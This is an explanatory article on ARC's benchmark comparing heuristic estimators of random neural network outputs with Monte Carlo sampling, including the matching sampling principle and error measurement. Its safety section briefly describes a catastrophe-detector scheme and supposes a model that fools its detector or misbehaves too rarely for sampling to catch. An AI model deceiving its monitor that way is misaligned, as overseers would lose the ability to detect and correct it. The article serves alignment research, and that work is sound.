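# Beating Monte Carlo sampling at matched compute: the benchmark for heuristic estimators of neural network outputs

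## The estimation problem and the error of plain sampling

A heuristic estimator predicts some statistic of a neural network's output, usually its average over random inputs, by reasoning from the network's weights under simplifying assumptions. The obvious alternative is Monte Carlo sampling, or plain sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results. Researchers therefore judge a heuristic estimator by whether its error is smaller than that of sampling with the same amount of computation. Most of the work on this comparison comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an organisation that studies the theory of AI alignment and prefers to call such estimators "mechanistic". ARC began with the simple case of an untrained network with random weights.

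### The network and the number to estimate

The network is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP: a chain of steps in which a matrix of weights multiplies a list of numbers and a simple nonlinear function then acts on each number separately. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, write it as

$$M_\theta(x) = W^{(L+1)}\,\phi\Big(W^{(L)} \cdots \phi\big(W^{(2)}\,\phi(W^{(1)}x)\big)\cdots\Big).$$

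Here $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, each $W^{(\ell)}$ is an $n \times n$ matrix, and $\theta$ stands for all $L+1$ matrices together. The width $n$ is the number of neurons in each layer, and the depth $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The function $\phi$ is by default the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. No ReLU follows the last matrix, and the network has no bias terms (constants added to each neuron). The first round of the public contest that ARC launched with the competition platform AIcrowd in 2026 used $n = 256$ and $L = 8$, which gives a little over half a million weights, a tiny network by the standards of modern machine learning.

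The inputs are Gaussian: each of the $n$ coordinates of $X$ is an independent draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If one feeds such a random input into the network, each output neuron produces a random number, and the task is to estimate the average of that number,

$$\mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_n)}\left[M_\theta(X)\right],$$

for all $n$ output neurons. An estimation algorithm receives the weights $\theta$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$, and it should return an answer that is off by around $\varepsilon$.

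Without the ReLU, the average output would be zero, because the inputs average to zero. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, so every hidden neuron has a positive average, and the last matrix combines these averages into a number that can have either sign. Wu and colleagues note that finding this number exactly is typically intractable, so the practical question is how well it can be approximated. They also point out that each output average can be read as the network's expected loss under a linear loss function. The toy problem is thus a small version of one that arises in every training run.

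### An average over inputs, scored over networks

The estimator approximates a network's average output over inputs, given that network's weights. A second average, over weights, is used only afterwards to measure how accurate the estimator is in general. To compute it, evaluators draw a set of weights, run the estimator, and record the squared error against the true answer for those weights. They repeat this with new weights and average the squared errors. In practice the true answer is unknown, so they use the result of a very long sampling run instead.

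For scoring, every weight is an independent draw from $\mathcal{N}(0, 2/n)$, a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $2/n$. The $1/n$ compensates for each neuron adding up $n$ terms, and the 2 compensates for the ReLU, which on average removes half of the squared size of a signal that is symmetric about zero. This scaling keeps activations from blowing up or dying away as they pass through the layers. Each output has a variance around 1, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*.

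For any fixed input, the output averaged over random weights is exactly zero, because the entries of the last matrix are as likely to be negative as positive. In terms Wu and colleagues borrow from statistical physics, they estimate a "quenched" average, in which the weights are frozen and the input varies, whereas most theory of wide random networks concerns "annealed" averages, in which the input is fixed and the weights vary. Annealed results describe a population of networks and do not by themselves yield an algorithm that computes one network's average output from its weights.

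### Bias, variance and mean squared error

Let $m$ be the true average of a single output neuron. An estimator returns a number $T$, which may be random, as when the estimator draws samples. The *bias* of $T$ is $\mathbb{E}[T] - m$, its average error. Its *variance* is $\mathbb{E}[(T - \mathbb{E}[T])^2]$, the average squared distance of $T$ from its mean. The *mean squared error*, or MSE, is $\mathbb{E}[(T - m)^2]$.

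These three quantities obey a simple identity. Write the error as $T - m = (T - \mathbb{E}[T]) + (\mathbb{E}[T] - m)$ and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because the first bracket has mean zero and the second is a constant. What remains is

$$\text{MSE} = \text{variance} + \text{bias}^2.$$

A heuristic estimator that uses no random numbers returns the same answer each time for the same network, so its variance is zero and its error is all bias. Sampling is unbiased, so its error is all variance. Wu and colleagues encountered this difference when they trained a small network on both kinds of estimate. They suggest it may favour sampling in training, because independent errors partly cancel over many steps while a bias may not. The difference also matters for a single estimate, since drawing more samples improves a sampling estimate but rerunning a deterministic estimator does not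 change its answer.

### Why the error of sampling falls as 1/N

The plain sampling estimate from $N$ independent inputs $X^{(1)}, \dots, X^{(N)}$ is

$$T_N = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r=1}^{N} M_\theta\big(X^{(r)}\big)$$

for each output neuron. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of that neuron's output over random inputs, that is, the variance of one forward pass (one run of the network on one input). The error of $T_N$ then follows in a few lines.

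1. Each term in the sum has mean $m$, so the average of $N$ of them also has mean $m$. The bias is zero. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, give this short proof for a general function and a general distribution.
2. The samples are independent, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances, $N\sigma^2$.
3. Dividing a random quantity by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$. The variance of $T_N$ is therefore $N\sigma^2 / N^2 = \sigma^2/N$.
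4. With zero bias, the MSE equals the variance:

$$\text{MSE}(T_N) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

The dimension of the input appears nowhere in this argument, a point that *Independent Monte Carlo* makes about the same derivation. A network with 256 inputs needs no more samples than a network with one, provided that $\sigma^2$ is the same. The contrast with a grid is stark: ten points along each of 256 axes would come to $10^{256}$ runs. (A wider network does cost more per sample, which is a matter of compute.)

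The typical error of plain sampling is the square root of the MSE, $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, so dividing the error by 10 means multiplying $N$ by 100. Törn's *Probabilistic Algorithms* describes this as one more decimal digit for a hundred-fold effort. If $\sigma = 1$, 100 samples give a typical error of 0.1 and 10,000 give 0.01. AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, the contest's introduction for newcomers, accordingly gives roughly 10,000 forward passes as the budget for 1% accuracy on a network of width 256 and depth 8. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, Wu and colleagues run their sampling baseline on $N = \lceil 1/\varepsilon^2 \rceil$ inputs, which yields an MSE of order $\varepsilon^2$ because the variance of one pass is of order 1.

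### Passing a description forward

The alternative is to follow the whole distribution of activations through the network. The calculation starts from an exact description of the inputs, in which every coordinate has mean 0 and variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated. If a layer's activations have mean vector $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (the table of how each pair of neurons varies together), then after multiplication by $W$ the mean is exactly $W\mu$ and the covariance is exactly $W\Sigma W^\top$. The means and covariances after a ReLU depend on the full shape of the distribution before it, which is usually assumed to be Gaussian. This is reasonable in a wide network, where each neuron adds up many small terms from the layer below, because such sums tend towards a Gaussian. Repeating the matrix and ReLU steps layer by layer gives an estimate of the mean output.

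The accuracy of the result depends on how much detail the description holds, and the standard way to add detail is with *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants of a set of random numbers are their means, and the second-order cumulants are their covariances. Wu and colleagues define all orders through the averages of products. For two variables, $\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j] = \kappa[X_i]\,\kappa[X_j] + \kappa[X_i, X_j]$, where $\kappa$ denotes a cumulant. The third-order cumulant of three variables is the part of $\mathbb{E}[X_iX_jX_k]$ that their means and covariances do not account for. All cumulants of a Gaussian distribution are zero from the third order upwards, so higher cumulants measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. An estimator can include as many orders as its compute budget allows. *Mean propagation* essentially stops at the first order, with some summary of the variances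 added, and *covariance propagation* stops at the second. *Cumulant propagation* is the general method and can go to any order.

### One neuron by hand

The smallest possible case needs no approximation. Let $Z$ be a single standard Gaussian number, and ask for the average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)$. Only positive values of $Z$ contribute, so the average is $\int_0^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz$, where $\varphi(z) = e^{-z^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ is the Gaussian density. The derivative of $\varphi(z)$ is $-z\varphi(z)$, which means that the integral is just $\varphi(0)$ minus the value of $\varphi$ at infinity, which is zero:

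$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399.$$

Now suppose we estimate the same number with 100 samples. The average of $\mathrm{ReLU}(Z)^2$ is 1/2, half the variance of $Z$, so one sample has variance $1/2 - 1/(2\pi) \approx 0.341$ and standard deviation about 0.584. The typical error of 100 samples is a tenth of that, 0.058, or roughly 15% of the answer. Reducing the typical error to 0.001 would take about 341,000 samples, whereas the formula takes one line.

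The same integral works for a Gaussian with any mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives it by writing the input as $\mu + \sigma z$ and integrating only over the region where this is positive, $z > -\mu/\sigma$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ReLU}] = \mu\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right) + \sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

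where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The formula is not new. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, credit its first use for neural networks to Frey and Hinton in 1999.

We can compute the average output of any network with one hidden layer exactly. Before the ReLU, hidden neuron $j$ is a weighted sum of independent standard Gaussians, so it is Gaussian with mean 0 and a standard deviation equal to the length of row $j$ of $W^{(1)}$. Its average after the ReLU is that length divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$. Multiplying the vector of these averages by the last matrix gives the network's average output. This takes about as much compute as one forward pass.

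In this case, with weights drawn from $\mathcal{N}(0, 2/n)$ and a large width, the squared row lengths are close to 2, and the true average of an output neuron has a mean square, over networks, of about $2/\pi \approx 0.64$. The variance of one forward pass is about $2 - 2/\pi \approx 1.36$. An estimator that ignores the weights and always returns zero therefore has an MSE of about 0.64, which is about what sampling achieves with two inputs, so it is easy to beat sampling at very small budgets.

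With a second hidden layer, the calculation is no longer exact, because the neurons there add up ReLU outputs, which are neither Gaussian nor independent of one another. As an extreme example, suppose that two hidden neurons always hold the same value $Z$, and that a neuron in the next layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(Z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(Z))$. The output is always zero, so one sample gives the right answer. An estimator that tracks each neuron's mean and variance but treats neurons as independent calculates that the difference has mean 0 and variance $2 \times 0.341 = 0.682$, and the formula above then gives 0.33. This error is all bias, so repeating the estimate doesn't reduce it. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) gives a closed formula for the exact covariance between the two neurons. An estimator that also tracks this covariance finds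 that the difference has variance zero and returns the right answer.

Random weights make such coincidences very unlikely. Wu and colleagues note that the covariance between two different neurons in a wide random network is typically of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. At width 256 that is about 0.06, compared with variances of order 1. The Gaussian description starts out nearly right, and the remaining error comes from many small dependences that build up with depth.

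## Why sampling is the reference point

Wu and colleagues call sampling "the strong default" for estimating averages of this kind. It only requires running the network, so it works on both untrained MLPs and commercial language models. The compute it needs is known in advance, because $N$ samples take $N$ forward passes. It is also unbiased, as derived above.

Sampling even supplies its own error bar. The $N$ outputs that produce the average $T_N$ also produce an estimate of the variance of one pass,

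$$s^2 = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{r=1}^{N}\big(M_\theta(X^{(r)}) - T_N\big)^2,$$

and $s/\sqrt{N}$ then estimates the typical error. Someone who runs 10,000 samples and finds $s = 1$ can quote the answer to within about 0.01 without ever seeing the true value. (This fails if the average depends on a rare event that none of the samples happens to hit.) A deterministic heuristic estimator usually offers nothing comparable. When it returned 0.33 for the two-neuron example above, where the truth was zero, nothing in the calculation gave the error away.

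The comparison is fair to the heuristic estimator, which can use the weights in any way. Sampling uses them only to run the network and, as AIcrowd puts it, learns nothing from the network's structure. An estimator that is less accurate than sampling at equal compute has therefore gained nothing from its freer use of the weights.

### Before the benchmark

ARC did not always judge its work this way. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, defined a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess at its value. Without information about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, their default is to guess $\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$. For instance, a random integer up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If one treats "$x$ is prime" and "$x+2$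 is prime" as independent, there should be about $N/\ln^2 N$ twin primes up to $N$. The same reasoning gives the same count for $x$ and $x+1$, which is badly wrong because one of the two is always even. An estimator given this argument should revise its estimate.

Christiano and his co-authors distinguished this kind of reasoning from Monte Carlo simulation and judged estimators by coherence. They listed six properties that a good estimator should have. For example, the estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and an irrelevant argument should not change the estimate. They knew of no estimator with all six properties, none of which sets a level of accuracy or a compute budget. They considered requiring that a new argument never move the estimate further from the truth, but left this out because they expected valid arguments to make some estimates worse.

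*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) later argued for another coherence condition, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the simplest form, if the estimator estimates $Y$ as $g$, it should estimate $Y - g$ as zero. An estimator that returned zero for every expression would satisfy this simplest form.

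ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the 2025 post that introduced the new benchmark, acknowledges that ARC previously had no way to judge whether its methods were "good enough". Comparing them with sampling gave ARC a test it could run as an experiment or settle with a proof.

### The safety motive

ARC ultimately wants to estimate the probability that an AI model does something catastrophic. It sketches a simple alignment scheme with a model $M$ and a "catastrophe detector" $C$, which reads the model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector might be a group of existing language models that investigate the output together. If the inputs $x$ come from a distribution $D$, the probability of catastrophe is the average $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[C(M(x))]$. Developers would change $D to raise this probability while training $M$ to lower it.

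ARC sees two main obstacles. The first is that a model cleverer than its detector could fool the detector. ARC hopes to flag inputs on which the detector returns 0 for an unusual reason, although an ARC researcher later wrote that nobody had yet turned this idea into a well-defined conjecture. The second obstacle is that misbehavior can be very rare. If the model misbehaves on one input in a billion, sampling needs around a billion runs to catch it once.

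In ARC's example, someone studies the detector and finds that it returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and that the conditions are independent for inputs from $D$. If each condition holds with probability $10^{-6}$, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Direct sampling would need roughly $10^{18}$ runs to estimate this, while estimating the three probabilities separately and multiplying them takes roughly $3 \times 10^6$. Each of the three is still estimated by sampling, so the whole gain comes from knowing that the conditions are independent.

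Real networks will not break up so neatly, and ARC does not expect people to be able to read their structure. It plans to monitor training for structure as it appears, turn that structure into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. The plan only makes sense if the estimator can do better than sampling, since otherwise developers could simply sample.

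### The matching sampling principle

ARC's central conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. The first version concerns a network $M_\theta$ that takes $n$ random bits as its input $x$ and returns a number. For every architecture $M$ there should be an estimator $\mathbb{G}_M$, and for every choice of parameters $\theta$ a short explanation $\pi$, such that for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ the estimate $\mathbb{G}_M(\theta, \pi, \varepsilon)$ meets three conditions:

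1. The estimator runs in time $O\big(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\,\text{Time}(M_\theta)\big)$, which is the time that about $1/\varepsilon^2$ forward passes take.
2. Its squared error is at most $\varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)]$.
3. It is mechanistic.

Conditions 1 and 2 match the compute and error of plain sampling with $N = 1/\varepsilon^2$. The explanation is an extra input that sampling does not get. It is a string in some formal language, at most a constant times as long as $\theta$. ARC wants it short partly so that an algorithm can learn it alongside the parameters. A more philosophical reason is that an object with far more structure than its own size would be an "outrageous coincidence".

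The error condition allows no extra constant factor, but the $O$ in the time condition does. An estimator that took fifty times as long as sampling to reach the same error would still satisfy the principle, as long as that factor did not grow as $\varepsilon$ shrank. A comparison at matched compute is stricter, because the same estimator would clearly lose to sampling.

ARC itself points out that this first version does not work, because the explanation could contain the value of $\mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]$ and the estimator could copy it out. This would take almost no time and have no error, but it would not give anyone any understanding of the network.

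To repair the statement, ARC gives the network a second input $c$, called the context, and asks for the average over $x$ when $c$ is random. The explanation may depend on $\theta$ but not on $c$. If the context has $n_c$ bits, there are $2^{n_c}$ different averages to estimate, and once $n_c$ is at all large no short explanation can list them. It has to contain something that helps with questions nobody has asked yet. The error condition becomes

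$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(\mathbb{G}_M(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\text{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

and the rest of the statement stays as it was. This is the version that ARC stands behind. It would be too much to demand a small error for every single $c$. The network might treat $c$ as a computer program and run it on $x$, and then the estimator would have to cope with the worst possible program without any advice about it.

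The random MLP is a special case of the principle in which the weights are the context, $\theta$ is empty and the estimator gets no explanation. The average over random networks, used above to score estimators, is therefore part of the principle itself. An estimator satisfies the principle if it matches sampling on average over the weights, even if it does badly on a few networks.

Wu and colleagues also make a much bolder general conjecture, that mechanistic estimation can match any estimation procedure if it is given the training history or selection process behind any parameters. They note that it should then be possible to estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play. ARC also shows that a single estimator for all computer programs, each stopped after a million steps, would yield estimators for every other architecture.

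### Finding the explanation during training

A good explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second formulation, called "train and explain". Let $T$ be a training algorithm that turns a string of random bits $s$ (the random initial weights and the random choices of training data) into parameters $\theta$. Every such $T$ should have an explaining algorithm $E$ that turns the same $s$ into an explanation $\pi$ and takes at most a constant factor longer than $T$. The conditions on the estimator are the same as before, except that the error is now averaged over $s$ as well as $c$. In practice, $E$ would follow the training run and add to the explanation as the network picks up structure. If $E$ took as long as training, the total running time would double, which ARC considers worthwhile to avoid catastrophe.

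The original principle is the special case in which $T$ and $E$ both have unlimited compute, so $T$ can pick the worst parameters and $E$ can pick the most helpful explanation.

Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights in the same way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case, which is a reason to watch the training run instead.

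The explanation may also contain claims that the estimator cannot check. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random settings of $\theta$ and keeps one whose average output is, by chance, unusually high. An explaining algorithm with access to the search could report this but would have no short proof of it. ARC accepts such unverifiable reports. The alternative would be to let the estimator run longer by a factor of the size of $\theta$, which ARC does not expect to be feasible in practice.

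### Why the aim is to match sampling

A principle that an estimator can match sampling may seem too modest, because the safety scheme needs one that does far better. ARC's reasoning starts from a Boolean circuit with 100 input bits. A simple heuristic calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is about 0.49, a gap that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. One possible cause is a connection that the calculation missed, which an explanation can point out. For the small circuit $(x_1 \wedge x_2) \wedge (x_2 \wedge x_3)$, mean propagation gives 1/16 instead of 1/8, because it treats the two brackets as independent although both contain $x_2$.

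The other possibility is an accident. Suppose only the first ten bits affect the output, and the output is effectively a coin flip for each of their 1,024 settings. It happens to be 1 for 49% of the settings. A good explanation would include the fact that the other ninety bits are irrelevant, but not the 49%, because there is no reason for it. The estimator has to find that number by running the circuit on the 1,024 settings.

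Now let $1/\varepsilon^2 = 512$, so that there is time for only half of them. The estimator checks 512 settings and assumes an average of one half for the rest. Each unchecked value has variance 1/4, so the MSE is

$$\frac{512 \times \tfrac14}{1024^2} = \frac{1}{8192}.$$

Plain sampling with 512 runs has an MSE of $\tfrac14/512 = 1/2048$. The estimator's MSE is a quarter of that, so its typical error is 0.011 instead of 0.022. No method could do better than the estimator with 512 runs, because the remaining values are coin flips.

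The same calculation for $k$ checked settings gives a lead of $1024^2/\big(k(1024-k)\big)$, which is smallest at $k = 512$. The lead is about 17 with either 64 or 960 checks. ARC's example therefore uses the budget at which structure helps least. ARC expects it to be common for there to be a range of budgets where the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling. If so, a principle that covers all networks and all tolerances can guarantee only that mechanistic estimates match sampling.

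ARC also expects an estimator that matches sampling everywhere to beat it by a wide margin on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. This is a further hope that does not follow from the principle as stated, and the argument for safety depends on it.

### Cleverer samplers

Plain sampling is the simplest sampling method, and an estimator that beat it by a factor of two would not have shown much, because other sampling methods can do as well or better. Importance sampling draws more inputs from the regions that matter most and reweights the results to compensate. Quasi-Monte Carlo replaces independent random inputs with points that cover the space more evenly. Wu and colleagues tried quasi-Monte Carlo on their random networks and found it better than plain sampling by a factor of around 1 to 10, much less than the gain from their own algorithms. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature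 for White-Box Activation Estimation*, skye_nygaard (2026), a contestant in the ARC and AIcrowd contest, reported a score 4.2 times better than the Monte Carlo reference using a fixed set of inputs that did not depend on the network, though part of that gain came from a faster way of multiplying matrices.

Eric Neyman, lead author of *Competing with sampling*, has replied to this objection. He argues that clever samplers do better because they exploit structure in the network, and a mechanistic estimator can exploit the same structure. He also has a more formal argument, which starts with any unbiased clever sampler and treats the whole procedure as a new network $M'$ whose input is the sampler's random bits.

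- The average output of $M'$ is the average output of the original network.
- The variance of $M'$ is the MSE of the clever sampler.
- One forward pass of $M'$ costs as much as one run of the clever sampler.

If we apply the matching sampling principle to $M'$ with $\varepsilon = 1$, we get a mechanistic estimator that takes about as long as the clever sampler, with an error no larger than the sampler's.

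The argument assumes that the sampler is unbiased, but this matters little. If the sampler is biased, the mechanistic estimator has the same bias, and its MSE is at most twice the sampler's. A more serious problem is that $M'$ is a new architecture. The principle provides a separate estimator for each architecture, with its own hidden constant in the run time, not a single estimator that works for every sampler. Neyman acknowledges a gap of this kind and claims only that the conclusion "almost follows".

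More importantly, the argument assumes the principle in a very general form. It shows that ARC's conjecture, if true, already covers clever samplers. It does not establish whether, for example, covariance propagation beats quasi-Monte Carlo on a given network, which we can only learn by measuring both.

### What counts as mechanistic

ARC acknowledges that the third condition in the principle is undefined. The condition is still necessary, because without it plain sampling would satisfy the principle on average, leaving nothing to conjecture.

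ARC informally describes mechanistic estimation as deductive reasoning from the network's structure, and sampling as inductive reasoning from examples. Suppose a simple argument gives an average output of 0 for a network with $n$ input bits, but running the network on 100 inputs gives 1 every time. Sampling would return 1. A mechanistic estimator should return $100/2^n$, because it has no structural argument that the other inputs behave like those 100. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator should return 1 only once it has that explanation.

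In a more recent formulation from ARC, a mechanistic estimate should never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour, whether in the whole network, one of its parts or anything computed from it. It can still use random choices. Suppose we want to estimate how evenly the numbers up to $2^{30}$ split between those with an even number of prime factors and those with an odd number. Both methods can pick $m$ of the numbers at random and add up $+1$ for each one with an even count and $-1$ for each one with an odd count. Sampling then divides the total by $m$, while the mechanistic version divides it by $2^{30}$, in effect counting every unchecked number as zero.

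These descriptions do not quite agree with others. AIcrowd tells contestants that mechanistic estimation works "instead of running forward passes", which would rule out ARC's own example with 100 inputs. ARC's example of the three independent conditions estimates each factor by sampling, which breaks ARC's later rule. The published summary of *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, presents the principle as a potential formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. That definition would be circular as long as the principle contains the undefined word.

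The missing definition of "mechanistic" has little effect on the comparisons on random MLPs. Cumulant propagation draws no samples, so it counts as mechanistic on any of these accounts, and its measured error doesn't depend on the label. The definition matters more for the general conjecture. Researchers can confirm the principle for one architecture by producing an estimator that everyone accepts as mechanistic, but to refute it they would have to show that no such estimator exists, which they cannot do without a definition.

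### Surprise accounting

ARC has another way of grading explanations, which it calls surprise accounting. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* measures in bits how surprising a fact remains once we have an explanation for it:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the things in the explanation that just happened to work out, and the second measures how unlikely the fact still is given the explanation.

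ARC's worked example is a Boolean circuit with eight inputs that always outputs TRUE. Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could give TRUE or FALSE, so the total surprise is 256 bits. Noticing that the final gate is an OR gate uses one bit and raises the probability of each TRUE to 3/4, so the total falls to $1 + 256\log_2(4/3) \approx 107$ bits. The bottom half of the circuit is the exact negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always TRUE. Verifying this gate by gate uses 22 more bits and removes the remaining surprise, which brings the total to 23 bits.

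ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, includes a case where ARC graded one explanation in both ways. The network has 10 parameters and finds the position of the smaller of two numbers, with an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000. ARC worked out the regions of input space in which the network is linear, and from these it estimated the accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000 using a handful of operations. Sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs. The surprise came to about 40 bits:

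- 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights
- 4 for comparing coefficients in four of the regions
- 22 for two near-exact coincidences in the other two

ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. In this case ARC judged informally, without measuring, that 40 bits "plausibly" matched.

An advantage of surprise accounting is that an explanation can't lower its total surprise just by stating the answer. Asserting that the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 inputs adds as many bits as it removes, so there is no need for a random context. But surprise accounting ignores compute. Any step that does not depend on the weights adds zero bits, however long it takes, so we can't judge from a low total whether the estimate was worth computing.

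ARC now relies mainly on error against compute, which it finds easier to work with and closer to the problem of estimating rare catastrophes. It also thinks matching sampling is generally easier than full understanding. Even so, ARC would consider it a major research breakthrough to match sampling on a 432-parameter network in the same collection.

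## How the error of an estimator is measured

The matching sampling principle measures an estimator's squared error relative to the variance of the network's output, and Wu and colleagues use the same scale in their experiments. They tested random ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256 and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To compare depths, they truncated one network after different numbers of layers.

### Ground truth and the unit of error

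The *ground truth* is the result of a long sampling run, used in place of the true answer. Wu and colleagues measure an estimator's error in four steps.

1. They run the network on $2^{34}$ random inputs, about 17 billion, and average the outputs. This takes far more compute than any estimator under test.
2. They use the same outputs to estimate the variance of a single forward pass.
3. They square the difference between each estimate and the ground truth, then average the squares over all output neurons and over five random seeds.
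4. They divide this MSE by the variance from step 2. The result is the *variance-normalised MSE*.

On this scale plain sampling with $N$ inputs scores exactly $1/N$. Its MSE on output neuron $i$ is $\sigma_i^2/N$, as derived earlier, and $N$ is the same for every neuron and every network. It therefore comes out of the average. With a bar for the average over neurons and networks,

$$\frac{\overline{\sigma_i^2/N}}{\overline{\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

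This is an expected value, and the error of any single sampling run will be somewhat above or below it. But it lets the sampling line on a plot of error against compute be drawn without running an experiment.

An estimator's normalised error also gives the number of Monte Carlo samples needed to match its accuracy. An estimator with a normalised error of $10^{-4}$ is as accurate as sampling with 10,000 forward passes, whatever the units of the output.

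We can divide each network's MSE by its own variance and then average the ratios, or divide the average MSE by the average variance. The two methods give the same result for sampling but can differ for a heuristic estimator. The first gives a lot of weight to networks whose output barely varies, since even a small error is large relative to their variance. ARC's principle uses the second, with an average over networks on each side of the inequality.

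### The noise floor

The ground truth is itself a sampling estimate, so it has an error of its own. Suppose it comes from $M$ samples and equals $m + \eta$, where $m$ is the true average and $\eta$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2/M$. The measured error of an estimate $T$ is then $(T - m) - \eta$. If the noise is independent of the estimate, the cross term averages to zero and

$$\text{measured MSE} = \text{true MSE} + \frac{\sigma^2}{M}.$$

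After normalisation, the extra term is $1/M$, which is about $6 \times 10^{-11}$ with $2^{34}$ samples. A perfect estimator would get this score, and any estimator whose own error is well below it would get nearly the same score, so the scores can't be used to rank them. An evaluator can subtract $1/M$, but this helps only a little because the actual noise fluctuates around that value.

The floor for the ARC and AIcrowd contest is higher. WhestBench's *How Ground Truth Is Generated*, in the documentation for the contest's scoring software, gives $10^9$ samples per network for the official test sets, hence a normalised floor of $10^{-9}$. The contest doesn't normalise, so the documentation quotes the floor in raw units. For networks of width 256 and depth 8, the variance of one pass is about 0.18, so the floor is $0.18/10^9 \approx 2 \times 10^{-10}$. Contestants who generate ground truth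 on their own machines get 2.56 million samples by default, which raises the floor to about $7 \times 10^{-8}$. Covariance propagation has a raw MSE of about $3.7 \times 10^{-5}$ on these networks, so at present even the higher floor is negligible by comparison.

Because of the floor, an evaluator needs well over 10 billion forward passes per network to demonstrate a normalised error of $10^{-10}$, however little compute the estimator uses.

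### The variance shrinks with depth

Wu and colleagues treat the variance of one pass as a constant because they hold the depth fixed. The variance changes considerably with depth, and we can calculate how.

Take one network and two independent random inputs $X$ and $X'$. Because the inputs are independent, the average of $M_\theta(X)\,M_\theta(X')$ for one output neuron is $m^2$, the square of its average output. So

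$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[M_\theta(X)^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[M_\theta(X)\,M_\theta(X')\big].$$

The second term is large if the network gives similar outputs for unrelated inputs. Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, study this similarity in random ReLU networks. They follow the angle $\theta_\ell$ between the two lists of activations after $\ell$ layers. In the limit of infinite width the angle obeys

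$$\cos\theta_{\ell+1} = \frac{\sin\theta_\ell + (\pi - \theta_\ell)\cos\theta_\ell}{\pi}.$$

Two independent Gaussian inputs with many coordinates are almost perpendicular, so we start from $\cos\theta_0 = 0$. In the network of Wu and colleagues, each output has a mean square of 2 at every depth, averaged over networks, so the variance of one pass is about $2(1 - \cos\theta_L)$. For one hidden layer, the rule gives $\cos\theta_1 = 1/\pi$ and a variance of $2 - 2/\pi \approx 1.36$, which agrees with the direct calculation above. Applying the rule repeatedly gives the other rows.

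| Hidden layers | $\cos\theta_L$ | Variance of one pass | Normalised MSE of always answering zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 1.36 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 8.7 |

A deep random network is close to a constant function. Its average output, which the estimator has to find, is large compared with how much the output varies across inputs, so a single sample is already a decent estimate. At eight layers, always answering zero has five times the error of a single sample.

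Under the infinite-width rule, $1 - \cos\theta_\ell$ falls like $1/\ell^2$ at large depth. Jakub and Nica show that the typical angle falls faster at finite width $n$, because $\ln \sin^2\theta_\ell$ decreases by roughly an extra $2/n$ per layer. The infinite-width rule alone decreases it by about $2/\ell$ at layer $\ell$, so the extra decrease matters only once the depth is comparable to the width. Their simulations at width 256 show a clear gap by layer 30.

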